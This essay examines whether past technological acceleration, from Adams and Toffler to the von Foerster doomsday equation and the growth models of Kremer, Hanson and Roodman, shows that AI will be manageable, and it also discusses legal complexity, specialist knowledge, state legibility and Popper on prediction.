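# Technological acceleration, the governing of societies, and history as evidence about AI

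## The argument from history and its premises

For more than a century, writers have warned that technology would soon change faster than societies could follow. Yet governments still collect taxes, courts still sit, and people live more or less calmly among machines that their great-grandparents would not have recognised. Many people therefore make an argument from history about artificial intelligence (AI): if steam, electricity, nuclear physics and the internet did not make societies unmanageable, then AI probably will not either.

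The argument from history is popular in late 2026. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, Kitson (2026) recalls that newspapers of the 1940s called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might reduce humanity to "degenerate serfs". In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented.

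In December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. At the leading AI companies, they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. More than a billion people use AI, but the methods for monitoring these systems and keeping them in line with human wishes remain imperfect.

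### Four warnings

The American historian Henry Adams tried to quantify the worry. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he used coal to measure the power available to society and estimated that the world's coal output, measured as useful power, had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. A traveller in 1905 could hire 30,000 steam-horsepower to cross the ocean. Halving that figure for each earlier decade gave Adams 234 horsepower for 1835, which seemed accurate enough for his purpose. He pictured the human mind as a comet falling towards the sun, drawn ever faster by the forces it had discovered, and concluded that one more generation at this pace would require "a new social mind". He also conceded, as later optimists would argue, that the mind had reacted successfully for five or ten thousand years and that nothing yet proved it would fail, "but it would need to jump".

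In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn distinguished material culture (machines, houses, goods) from the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to it, and argued that in modern times the material part usually changes first. He called the delay before the rest catches up cultural lag. Americans, for example, went on cutting their forests as if the supply were endless for at least a quarter of a century after conservation had become sensible. Since inventions were arriving faster and faster, Ogburn expected such lags to pile up, possibly until societies cleared them wholesale in a revolution. A weakness of the theory is that identifying a lag requires judging when the old policy went out of date, which Ogburn admitted was hard. Critics attacked the concept as subjective, but it stayed influential, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, partly because it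 let social scientists take sides on social questions while appearing impartial.

The journalist Alvin Toffler placed the bottleneck in individuals rather than institutions. In a 1965 magazine essay, quoted in Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016), he asked readers to imagine an entire society "suddenly transported into this new world". The result, which he named future shock, would resemble a traveller's culture shock, except that nobody could go home. Five years later, in *Future Shock*, he argued that people can respond only at a limited pace, so they fall behind as their surroundings speed up. He forecast that millions of psychologically normal people would suffer "an abrupt collision with the future" before 2000, and that a "massive adaptational breakdown" would follow unless people quickly learned to control the rate of change.

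In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would build intelligences greater than their own. Once these intelligences did the inventing, progress would speed up, and they would design still more intelligent successors in still less time. Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician John von Neumann had already talked of an approaching singularity in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would only get a glut of technology that they never properly absorbed.

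These warnings have not all failed in the same way. The period Vinge gave has not ended, and Ogburn set no date. A world war came within Adams's "one generation longer", and whether a society that fights a world war has coped depends largely on what one means by coping. Toffler's forecast is the clearest failure. It was conditional, but it is hard to believe that the world escaped breakdown by taking Toffler's advice, which included a "technology ombudsman" to help screen inventions and citizens' assemblies to debate long-term goals. Slaughter, in *From future shock to social foresight*, describes a few attempts at such assemblies, including a televised vote on possible futures in Hawaii, but judges that most of the ideas needed much more work before anyone could put them into practice.

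One explanation for why the breakdown did not come is that people are more adaptive and resilient than Toffler forecast. A professional futurist reaches this conclusion in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), while allowing that there is a case on the other side. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave a different answer in *Future Shock* (1971), a short essay that borrows the book's title. He argued that technology had changed daily life far more between 1890 and 1930, when electric light, telephones, cars and radio came into common use, than in the decades since. An atomic power station is a great technical advance, but it makes no difference to the person who presses the light switch. The futurist Andrew Curry expresses similar doubts in Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020). He notes that since at least Roman times, people have claimed that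 change is speeding up, and he finds Toffler's case for it close to circular because it relies so heavily on experts who agreed.

Both answers count against Toffler, but only the answer from resilience could support the argument from history. If McCarthy and Curry are right, Toffler's readers never experienced a real speed-up, so their composure in the year 2000 is poor evidence of how people would respond to one.

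### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Technological change has sped up over the long run.
2. Societies have not become harder to understand or govern as a result.
3. This is because the ability to adapt grew along with change.
4. AI is a further acceleration of the same kind.
5. So AI will probably be manageable too.

People rarely state all five steps, and the wording makes some difficulties easy to miss. In step 1, acceleration means a rise in the rate of change itself, as when output's doubling time gets shorter. Fast growth alone is not enough. The coal output Adams cited doubled every ten years for sixty years, which is a steady percentage rate and so not acceleration in this sense. He got acceleration only by assuming that the doubling time was longer in the eighteenth century, at twenty-five or fifty years, and he admitted that this figure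 was a guess.

Step 2 makes two claims, one about understanding a society and one about governing it. Individuals do the understanding, well or badly, and Adams thought the average mind had already given up by 1850. Governability is the extent to which institutions can detect problems, decide what to do about them and carry out those decisions. A society can be governable even if individuals don't understand it. For example, a regulator can shut down a reactor even if voters don't understand its physics.

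Without step 3, the first two steps describe a run of good outcomes but give no reason to expect another. Perhaps societies began with a large reserve of adaptability and have been using it up. A bridge doesn't become stronger by carrying heavier lorries every year, and an engineer who infers that it can carry any lorry will eventually be wrong. But if the progress that unsettles societies also gives them better tools for spotting trouble and faster ways to organise a response, acceleration helps to remedy the problems it causes, and the good record has a cause that might persist.

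Step 4 is the only step of the argument that concerns AI, and two forecasting terms help explain it. A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups a new case to estimate how it will turn out. The base rate is how often the outcome in question occurred within that set. Kitson's reference class is past alarms about new technology, which Kitson considers overblown, so the base rate of justified alarm is very low. The essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* instead places AI among transitions, meaning periods in which a society's basic way of producing changes, such as the spread of farming or of industry. It finds a high base rate of serious harm among the people who lived through them. The essay also mentions a third possible class, the emergence of a new and smarter species, which is close to Vinge's view. The history of machines provides no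 base rate for that class.

Everyone in this dispute may be reporting the past accurately, because they are counting different things. Settling which class AI belongs in requires an argument about what AI is and does, which more counting can't provide.

*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, traces the ideas behind AI back through the expert systems of the 1980s and the first machine learning of the 1950s to Alan Turing's work on algorithms in the 1930s. It attributes the recent leap to more data, more processing power and cheap cloud computing. The commentary acknowledges that if AI were a technology like none before, the calm record of the last two hundred years would be "much less reassuring".

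The history of ideas seems the wrong kind of evidence for how suddenly a technology will affect society, though, because a technology can develop gradually and still have abrupt effects. The physics behind the atomic bomb built up over half a century, but the bomb's effects in August 1945 were sudden. ITIF makes a stronger argument when it points to what AI cannot do, such as work without human oversight in medicine, law or scientific research. But that was a judgement about the systems of September 2025, and it needs checking again each time the systems improve.

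### Three conclusions of different strength

The word "manageable" in step 5 is ambiguous. It may mean only that AI will not end civilisation. A stronger reading is that AI will not overwhelm institutions, so governments and courts will keep detecting and handling problems. The strongest is that AI needs no unusual precautions, because the ordinary adjustment of rules as problems appear will be enough. ITIF moves from the weakest reading to the strongest within a single page. It observes that past technologies did not bring widespread job losses or instability, infers that the risks of AI will be manageable in much the same way, and concludes that the evidence does not warrant stringent regulation.

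The historical record is strongest as evidence that civilisation survives new technology, since all sides agree that no technology has yet ended it. But survival is a low standard. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* reports that farming brought around ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, and that industry raised mortality in Britain in the mid-nineteenth century. Civilisation survived both, but hundreds of governments have fallen in the meantime. Its survival therefore does not show that institutions coped, let alone that people living through a transition did not need precautions.

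Another problem with inferring that precautions are unnecessary is that past societies took some. Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents, which by one estimate Ogburn cites killed around 25,000 people in the United States in 1913. American states passed laws obliging employers to compensate injured workers, safety campaigns began at almost the same time, and accident frequency in one large group of iron and steel plants fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. Ogburn did not think the laws were the only cause. Still, if factory machinery proved manageable, that is partly because people took measures to make it safer, and it would be odd to cite that result as a reason to omit such measures.

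A defender of the argument can fairly reply that compensation laws were the kind of ordinary adjustment ITIF recommends for AI, through "evolving rules, practices, and system refinements". Legislators passed them after the harm had become plain. That was too late for the workers already dead but soon enough for society as a whole, because machines killed people a few at a time and left the rest of society intact, so each state could watch, argue and try again. The case against unusual precautions therefore needs a premise missing from the five steps, that the worst harms from AI will also come piecemeal and leave room for correction. Perhaps they will. The phrase "of the same kind" in step 4 could be read to include this premise, but step 4 would then be a much larger claim than the one about Turing and cloud computing.

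Even a very strong historical case for survival would not settle whether a precaution is worth taking, because that also depends on the size of the possible loss, the cost of the precaution and how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of some loss *L* by an amount *d*. Setting aside any aversion to risk, it is worth taking when *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. If history makes someone 99 per cent confident that AI will not end civilisation, and a precaution would halve the remaining 1 per cent risk, then *d* is 0.005. If the loss counts as 10,000 units, the precaution is worth taking at any cost below 50 units.

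History does offer evidence of what societies lose by holding technology back. ITIF argues that the balance of electricity, motor transport and computing was "overwhelmingly positive" despite harms such as pollution and accidents, and a society that had held these technologies back out of fear would have lost a great deal. Anyone proposing to slow AI down has to account for that loss. But this argument is separate from the one about survival, and its strength depends on the precaution proposed. The success of electrification is a weaker objection to a short safety test before release than to a worldwide halt to development, because the test would give up far less.

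## Whether change has in fact accelerated

Few people doubt that a modern lifetime contains more technological change than a medieval one, but economists disagree about how the speed-up happened. Growth may have quickened more or less continuously for thousands of years, or jumped once or twice and otherwise stayed fairly steady. This matters to the argument from history because coping with fast but steady change is different from coping with change that keeps accelerating.

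### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A simple law covers both possibilities:

*g* = *s* · *y*^*B*

Here *y* is the size of a population or an economy, *g* is its growth rate and *s* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. When *B* is 0, the growth rate is the same at every size, so growth is exponential. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would then double every 23 years.

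When *B* is above 0, growth is hyperbolic: the growth rate *g* rises as the economy gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *B* is 1, doubling the economy's size also doubles its growth rate. Starting from 3 per cent growth, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about eight and the one after that about four. The curve reaches infinity after about 33 years, because an endless series of doublings, each half as long as the last, fits into that time. The time to reach infinity is 1/(*B* × *g*), so a smaller positive *B* only delays that point. With *B* at 0.55 and growth at 3 per cent, it is about 61 years away.

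No real economy or population can become infinite, so the law must stop holding by the date at which it gives an infinite value. The law contains no information about what will cause it to fail.

### The doomsday equation

The most famous example appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and fitted this curve to them:

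*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

*N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. In the growth law, *B* is about 1.01. As *t* approaches 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the calculated population grows without limit.

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that creatures able to communicate might instead band together against nature, so that a larger population may live better and grow faster. Their curve fitted the historical estimates with a typical error of 7 per cent. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards, which placed the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

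| Year | Population by the formula | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% | about 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 3.7% | just over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 14% | just under 8 billion |

The forecast did well for about three decades. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who dates its first serious errors to around 1993. After that the gap widened quickly. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that, under the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. At the start of October 2026 the formula gave about 1.5 trillion people, while the actual population was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go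 infinite next month* (2026).

The day passed quietly. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the precise date was a joke. The paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way, so strictly the prediction runs until 2032, but it requires population growth to speed up, and growth has been slowing for more than half a century. David Roodman noted in a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had since fallen by half.

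The cause was a fall in births. Women had 5.3 children on average in 1963 and 2.2 in 2023. Through most of history, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep had supported more people at much the same standard of living. Over the last century or so, families in most of the world became richer and had fewer children, so the gains raised living standards instead. Rising income was one reason births fell, but child deaths also fell and contraception spread in the same decades. The fall in births broke the loop the formula relied on, in which each improvement produced more people, who then produced more improvements.

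The loop could not continue indefinitely. Under the formula, the population would have had to grow by more than 25 per cent a year by 2023. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so each would have needed to have roughly one baby every year. Nobody could tell from the curve whether famine, crowding or choice would end the loop first.

Cohen faults von Foerster for not allowing that people might choose smaller families. The equation does leave this out, but the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children. Von Foerster and his coauthors thought this would be extraordinarily difficult. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks it was really a criticism of projecting the past onto systems that adapt and regulate themselves (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday"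 equation*, 2026), in which case the forecast's failure supports von Foerster's argument.

The paper also contains a joke that mocks reasoning very like the argument from history. Population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so Von Foerster and colleagues concluded that people always manage to invent what they need to feed themselves. They called this the principle of "adequate technology". Since it had held for more than 100 generations, they were confident it would hold for at least three more, and so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve. Instead, "They will be squeezed to death." The joke works because having coped with one problem doesn't protect people against a different one. Food production did keep up and the squeeze never came, which supports the optimists. But the squeeze was avoided because people had fewer children, which the principle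 of adequate technology doesn't cover.

### Rival readings of the long run

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory to explain curves like von Foerster's and extended the population figures back a million years. He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that others can copy it, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. He also assumed that most people live close to subsistence, so that better technology soon produces more people rather than richer ones. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, which gives *B* = 1.

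Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that population size can explain so much of history. If good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, Kremer's theory suggests that a world of hunter-gatherers with today's population would soon be innovating faster than we are. Garfinkel admits that this example stretches the theory unfairly, but it shows how small a role the theory gives to institutions, culture and sources of energy. Roodman replied that economists already count institutions and culture as technology, since they use the term for anything that gets more output from the same inputs. A larger population may also mean more societies trying out different arrangements and setting examples for each other.

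Robin Hanson, another economist, proposed in 2000 that world output has instead passed through a series of exponential growth modes. It doubled about every 200,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and every fifteen years or less under industry. Within each mode *B* is 0, and growth accelerates at the transitions between modes. This account is no more reassuring than Kremer's, because Hanson extrapolated from the earlier jumps to a possible next mode in which output would double in days or weeks.

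Roodman objects that a sum of exponentials provides no mechanism for growth. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of industry were already growing at their own steady rate 12,000 years ago but were too small to notice until much later. Kremer's theory at least explains how each state of the world produces the next.

Roodman tried to improve on both by modelling the world's total output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He preferred output to population as a measure of the capacity to innovate. His worked example shows why growth in output might accelerate. Take an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation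 adds four units to each input instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6. Tripling the labour, capital and skills triples output, and tripling the technology triples it again, so output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

Textbook growth models usually avoid this outcome by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, no matter how much anyone invests in it. That assumption is convenient but hard to defend over thousands of years. When Roodman removed it, the simulated economies became unstable. They tended to explode under broadly plausible assumptions, and in a version where growth used up natural resources, they took off and then collapsed.

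To account for plagues, wars and lucky breaks, Roodman added random shocks to a simpler model with output as its only variable, and estimated *B* at about 0.55. He then ran the model forward thousands of times. In runs starting from 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one simulation but still had not exploded by 5000 CE in others. Starting from 2019, the middle estimate for the explosion was 2047, give or take 16 years. In the model, the chance that no explosion would ever occur was 1 in 10^69.

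That last probability was computed inside Roodman's model, so it means little if the model may be wrong, and Roodman produced good evidence that it was. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700, simulated the years to 1820 and compared the results with the actual figure for 1820. He then repeated the exercise for other dates. If the model were right, the actual figures should have been spread evenly across the range of simulated ones. In 1820, 1870 and 1913 they were all above the 90th percentile. Since 1990 they have been low four times in a row. Compared with a smooth hyperbolic trend, growth sped up more in the nineteenth century and has been slower and steadier in recent decades.

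### What the old figures can bear

All these curves depend on estimates for periods when nobody kept counts. Garfinkel found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the growth law to the population series up to 1700, the plausible values of *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes 0. Growth clearly quickened in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, and a one-off change fits the data at least as well.

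Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, accepted much of this in a long reply to Garfinkel but drew a different conclusion. On the standard figures, population grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the preceding 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated within the farming era. But Christiano thought it entirely possible that the figure for the year 1 is too low and that population only doubled between then and 1500. In that case, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth over the earlier period, which is quite believable, and the evidence for acceleration disappears.

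The figure for the year 1 is especially worrying. Many economists take their population data from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, quotes the compilers' explanation that their world total for that year "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they believed in. A number chosen because it lies on an exponential curve cannot help test whether growth was exponential. The compilers' total is 100 million below the agreed figure for the year 1000. If it is too low, growth will look too slow before the year 1 and too fast after it, which biases the data in Kremer's favour.

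Guinnane found the same habits throughout the atlas. It assigns 35 per cent of countries an identical rate of growth between the years 1 and 1000. Its figures for Burma begin in 400 BCE, but its evidence consists of a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. The compilers often seem to have decided what kind of economy a place had and then worked out how many people it could support. Researchers who use those population figures to measure economic growth are therefore partly measuring the compilers' opinions. Switching to the economist Angus Maddison's output series does not solve the problem, because its population figures for many countries before 1500 come straight from the atlas.

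Because the data are so poor, much depends on prior beliefs. Christiano considers continuous acceleration the simpler hypothesis. A model with three separate exponentials has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better, but he thinks it still fits the period after 1500 badly. Garfinkel gives more weight to the differences between eras. Before industrialization, most production was agricultural, energy came mainly from plants and muscles, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, and scientific research contributed almost nothing to growth. He thinks it would be surprising if one equation with constant parameters described growth both before and after industrialization.

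Christiano argued that this list counts against Garfinkel's view. If many separate things drive growth, they will tend to change at different times, and the total should rise smoothly. A sudden jump would require some reason for them all to change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, and that economic historians can trace some of the causal links between them, though he conceded that no account of those links is fully satisfying. This seems to be their main disagreement, and better population estimates would not completely resolve it.

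Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had spent too much effort on whether *B* equals 1. Any value above 0 means that growth speeds up with size, and Garfinkel agreed that testing for a positive value was more important. His range for the years before 1700 does not rule out a modest positive value. The early record therefore neither establishes nor refutes a long hyperbolic trend.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

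The records for the last sixty years are far better, and they show no general acceleration. Population growth has halved. Economic growth has held up better, with world output doubling between 2000 and 2019. That is about 3.7 per cent a year, which is extremely fast by the standards of most of history but much slower than a hyperbolic trend requires. Output would have had to be growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 for the curve to reach infinity in 2047 with *B* at 0.55. At the actual rate, the formula puts the date about fifty years after 2019 instead of 28, and the predicted date moves later whenever growth falls short of the trend.

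Growth in world output probably overstates the pace of invention, because part of it comes from poorer countries, China above all, adopting methods that richer countries already had. That kind of growth ends once they catch up. In the industrial countries, output per person grew at a fairly stable rate over the twentieth century, so its growth was roughly exponential.

It is harder to establish whether invention itself has slowed, because there is no agreed unit for counting ideas. Aircraft are often cited as a sign that it has. Roodman points out that the first moon landing and the Boeing 747 are both half a century old, and that flight progressed much more in the half-century before them than in the half-century since. Computer chips are the usual counterexample, but they have improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, and only because research effort grew so much. Nicholas Bloom and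 three fellow economists calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

People who expect acceleration to resume can accept all of this, because growth can speed up even while ideas get harder to find if research resources grow fast enough. Roodman notes that the world has never had more to spend on research, and that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Christiano regards an eventual return to acceleration as the single most likely outcome, though he grants that several decades of slower growth make stagnation more likely. Others suspect that the surge of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries was exceptional, and that industrial economies settle into steady growth of a few per cent a year afterwards. Output figures that stop in 2019 cannot settle the question, and they predate the AI systems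 of 2026.

### Output, invention, adoption and the felt pace of life

Much of the confusion over step 1 comes from treating "change" as one quantity, when it can mean four different things, any of which can speed up without the others. Output is how much an economy produces. Invention is the appearance of new techniques, and diffusion, or adoption, is their spread into use. The felt pace of life is how often people have to alter what they do.

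Invention, output, adoption and the felt pace of life do not always accelerate together. China's output accelerated for decades with the help of techniques that other countries had invented. The moon landings took exceptional invention but changed few people's routines. In the spring of 2020, adoption and the felt pace of life both jumped as hundreds of millions of people changed how they worked, shopped and met their friends within a few weeks. Yet world output fell that year, and the video calls that many of them relied on were an old invention.

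The distinction also helps clarify the dispute over *Future Shock*. McCarthy argued that daily life had changed more between 1890 and 1930 than in the decades after, which is a claim about adoption and how fast change felt. Growth figures cannot refute it, because an economy can double by producing more of the same cars and refrigerators. Nor does it show that output or invention had slowed.

Steady exponential growth can also feel like acceleration. At a constant percentage rate, each doubling adds as much to yearly output as all previous growth combined. The world economy, for example, doubled between 2000 and 2019. Anyone who counts new products, buildings or scientific papers will find more of them every year and may reasonably report that things are speeding up, even though the doubling time has not changed. Toffler's readers may have been describing this steady growth.

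The recent speed of economic growth is certainly new, whether or not growth is still accelerating. Hanson estimates that output in farming societies doubled every 900 years, which means it grew by about 6 per cent in a seventy-year lifetime. At the pace of 2000 to 2019, it would grow about thirteenfold in the same time.

For the argument from history, the timing of the acceleration matters more than its mathematical form. Output accelerated most clearly in the nineteenth century, when growth exceeded even the predictions of a model that assumes acceleration. Since about 1970, growth has been fast but has not accelerated. The relative calm of the last fifty years is therefore evidence that societies can live with rapid change. Evidence of how they cope with accelerating change comes mainly from the century before the First World War.

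## Whether societies have become harder to understand

Step 2 of the argument from history is that faster technological change has not made societies harder to understand or govern. The claim about understanding is hard to test because people may mean any of four things by it. The first is personal understanding, or how much of the surrounding world one person can explain. The second is collective expertise, or what all the specialists know between them. The third is how much a state can see of its own population and territory, which the political scientist James Scott called legibility. The fourth is foresight, or how well anyone can predict what comes next.

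A society can become harder to understand in some ways and easier in others. Most adults in a farming village of the 1600s could explain how to make nearly everything they ate, wore and lived in, while few people in a modern city could explain how water reaches their taps. But nobody in the villagers' kingdom knew why people caught the plague, and people who work in the city's hospitals do. The king's officials may have had no idea how many people lived in the village, whereas the city's officials have an address and a date of birth for almost everyone. Parents in the city can also count on full shops next winter, while the villagers couldn't predict whether the next harvest would fail. But the villagers could guess how their grandchildren would earn a living, and parents in the city have little idea.

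### The law and its readers

It is hard to measure how people's understanding of their society has changed over time. Law is an unusually good proxy because governments keep the old versions and the rules apply even to people who have never read them.

*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) compared yearly editions of the federal statutes of the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. In both countries, the statutes grew to more than one and a half times their 1994 length. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) added regulations, which government departments and agencies write under powers from the legislature. It counted words and cross-references, where one section of the law refers to another.

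| | Words in 1998 | Words in 2019 | Growth in words | Growth in cross-references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 15.2 million | 21.4 million | 41% | 40% |
| US regulations | 43.9 million | 84.3 million | 92% | 159% |
| German statutes | 5.0 million | 7.7 million | 54% | 67% |
| German regulations | 3.9 million | 5.4 million | 39% | 41% |

A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would have needed about two working years to read all American federal statutes and regulations in 1998, and about three and a half in 2019. These estimates exclude state law and court decisions.

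The cross-references matter because understanding one rule may require looking up several others. But the growth in their number probably overstates the added difficulty. Most sections receive very few references, while a small number receive hundreds, and this gap widened as the total grew. A reader who follows references therefore keeps returning to the same few sections. Coupette and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of navigating the law grew more slowly than the raw count suggests.

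It is much less clear that technology caused the growth. The statutes on social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries, and Katz and colleagues identify the expansion of the welfare state, and of the taxes that pay for it, as the main driver. The growth also did not accelerate. The number of chapters, sections and other units in the American statutes rose by about 4 per cent a year until 2010 and by about 2 per cent a year after that. Governments can also reduce the number of laws. Germany cut its federal acts from more than 1,800 in 2005 to around 1,550 in 2011, roughly the same number as in 1994, although its statutes as a whole were still much longer at the end of the period than at the start.

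The law is too long for any one person to read, but this was already true by 1998, and technological change was at most one of the reasons. It also may not matter much, since a baker, for example, needs to know the rules on flour, wages and tax, and can pay someone who knows the rest.

### What specialists know between them

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves them fewer years for inventing, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes them more dependent on teams. Jones found that inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work with others. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and leading inventors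 made their breakthroughs rose by about six years. Einstein published special relativity at 26, which would be far more unusual today.

This is good evidence that collective expertise has grown, since the burden exists only because there is so much more to learn. But narrower experts see less of the whole, so a problem that crosses several fields needs people who can explain their work to each other. The burden may also limit acceleration. If each inventor achieves less in a lifetime, a society needs more and more inventors to keep up the same pace, which fits the rising research effort behind computer chips.

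Collective expertise could also shrink. In 2026, the economist Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues published a model in which AI advice wears away the knowledge that a society holds in common. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, explain the mechanism with a simplified version. A doctor who puzzles out a difficult case helps the patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. If an AI system supplies the answer, the patient still benefits, but the doctor makes less effort and medicine learns less. Call the stock of common knowledge *G* and the average person's effort *e*. Each unit of effort adds an amount *λ* to the stock, and a fraction *δ* of the stock goes out of date or out of memory in each period. The stock in the next period is then

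*G*′ = (1 − *δ*)*G* + *λe*

The stock stays level when gains equal losses, at *G* = *λe*/*δ*. If AI permanently halves people's effort, the common stock eventually halves too. The decline can also reinforce itself, because the AI's advice draws on the same stock and gets worse as the stock shrinks.

A collapse of this kind requires people to cut their effort sharply as AI improves, and Acemoglu's paper does not estimate how sharply they do. The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats. Workers whom AI frees from routine tasks may also turn to harder problems that teach everyone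 more. Kallel and El Louadi also criticise the model for assuming that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That assumption is already wrong in at least one field, mathematics, where AI systems have solved famous open problems.

### What states can see

In 1780 the philosopher Richard Price argued that England's population had been shrinking since the previous century. Other writers disagreed, but nobody could settle the matter because there had been no census. Britain held its first in 1801, and the second, ten years later, showed that the population was growing fast.

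National accounts, which add up what a country produces and earns, came much later. When the Great Depression began, American officials had to judge the state of the economy from railway freight, share prices and other partial data. In 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets gave Congress estimates showing that national income had fallen by about half in three years. Most governments now publish such figures routinely. By this measure, societies have become much easier to understand, and this happened during the two centuries when technology changed fastest.

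Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) gives a reason to be careful with that conclusion. He argued that states made their societies legible partly by simplifying them. Local customs about names, measures and land made sense to locals but baffled outsiders, so officials imposed permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers that named one owner for each plot, which made it much easier to tax people and find recruits for the army.

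Scott's best-known example is German forestry. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted rows of a single species so that they could calculate the timber yield from a table. The first generation of trees grew very well, but later ones often did badly because the clearing had also removed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil healthy. The foresters' tables had included none of these. Scott thought the same error, on a far larger scale, contributed to the famines that followed Soviet collectivisation. In his account, record-keeping led to such disasters only when combined with overconfident planners, a state willing to use force and a population too weak to resist.

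Greater legibility therefore does not always bring greater understanding, because officials may know their own categories better than the society those categories describe. Rapid change makes this worse, since a statistical office can count only what it already has a category for. Free online services, for example, barely register in national accounts because their users pay nothing for them. Even so, a government that knows roughly how many people it has, where they live and what they earn can vaccinate them, pay them pensions and notice a recession, which an eighteenth-century government mostly could not do.

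### Popper's argument about new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that long-range foresight about history was impossible. His target was historicism, his name for doctrines such as Marxism that claim to predict the course of human history. Mises Wire sets out his argument in three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
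3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's argument depends mostly on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. His reason, in the philosopher Richard McDonough's paraphrase, is that predicting a discovery would mean knowing something before coming to know it. If a physicist had predicted the full theory of relativity in 1850, the theory would already have been known, and Einstein would have had nothing left to discover in 1905.

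This seems right about the content of a discovery, but people can predict a good deal about discoveries without knowing their content. The scientists who planned the Human Genome Project in 1990 did not know the sequence of human DNA, yet they expected to have it within fifteen years, and they finished slightly early. Engineers in the 1970s could forecast much cheaper computing before they could design the chips for it. Vinge relied on the same distinction in 1983, when he wrote that the process leading to superhuman intelligence could not yet be predicted but was "not important" (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). Popper's argument does not refute that kind of forecast, although it does suggest that the forecaster will know little about what follows.

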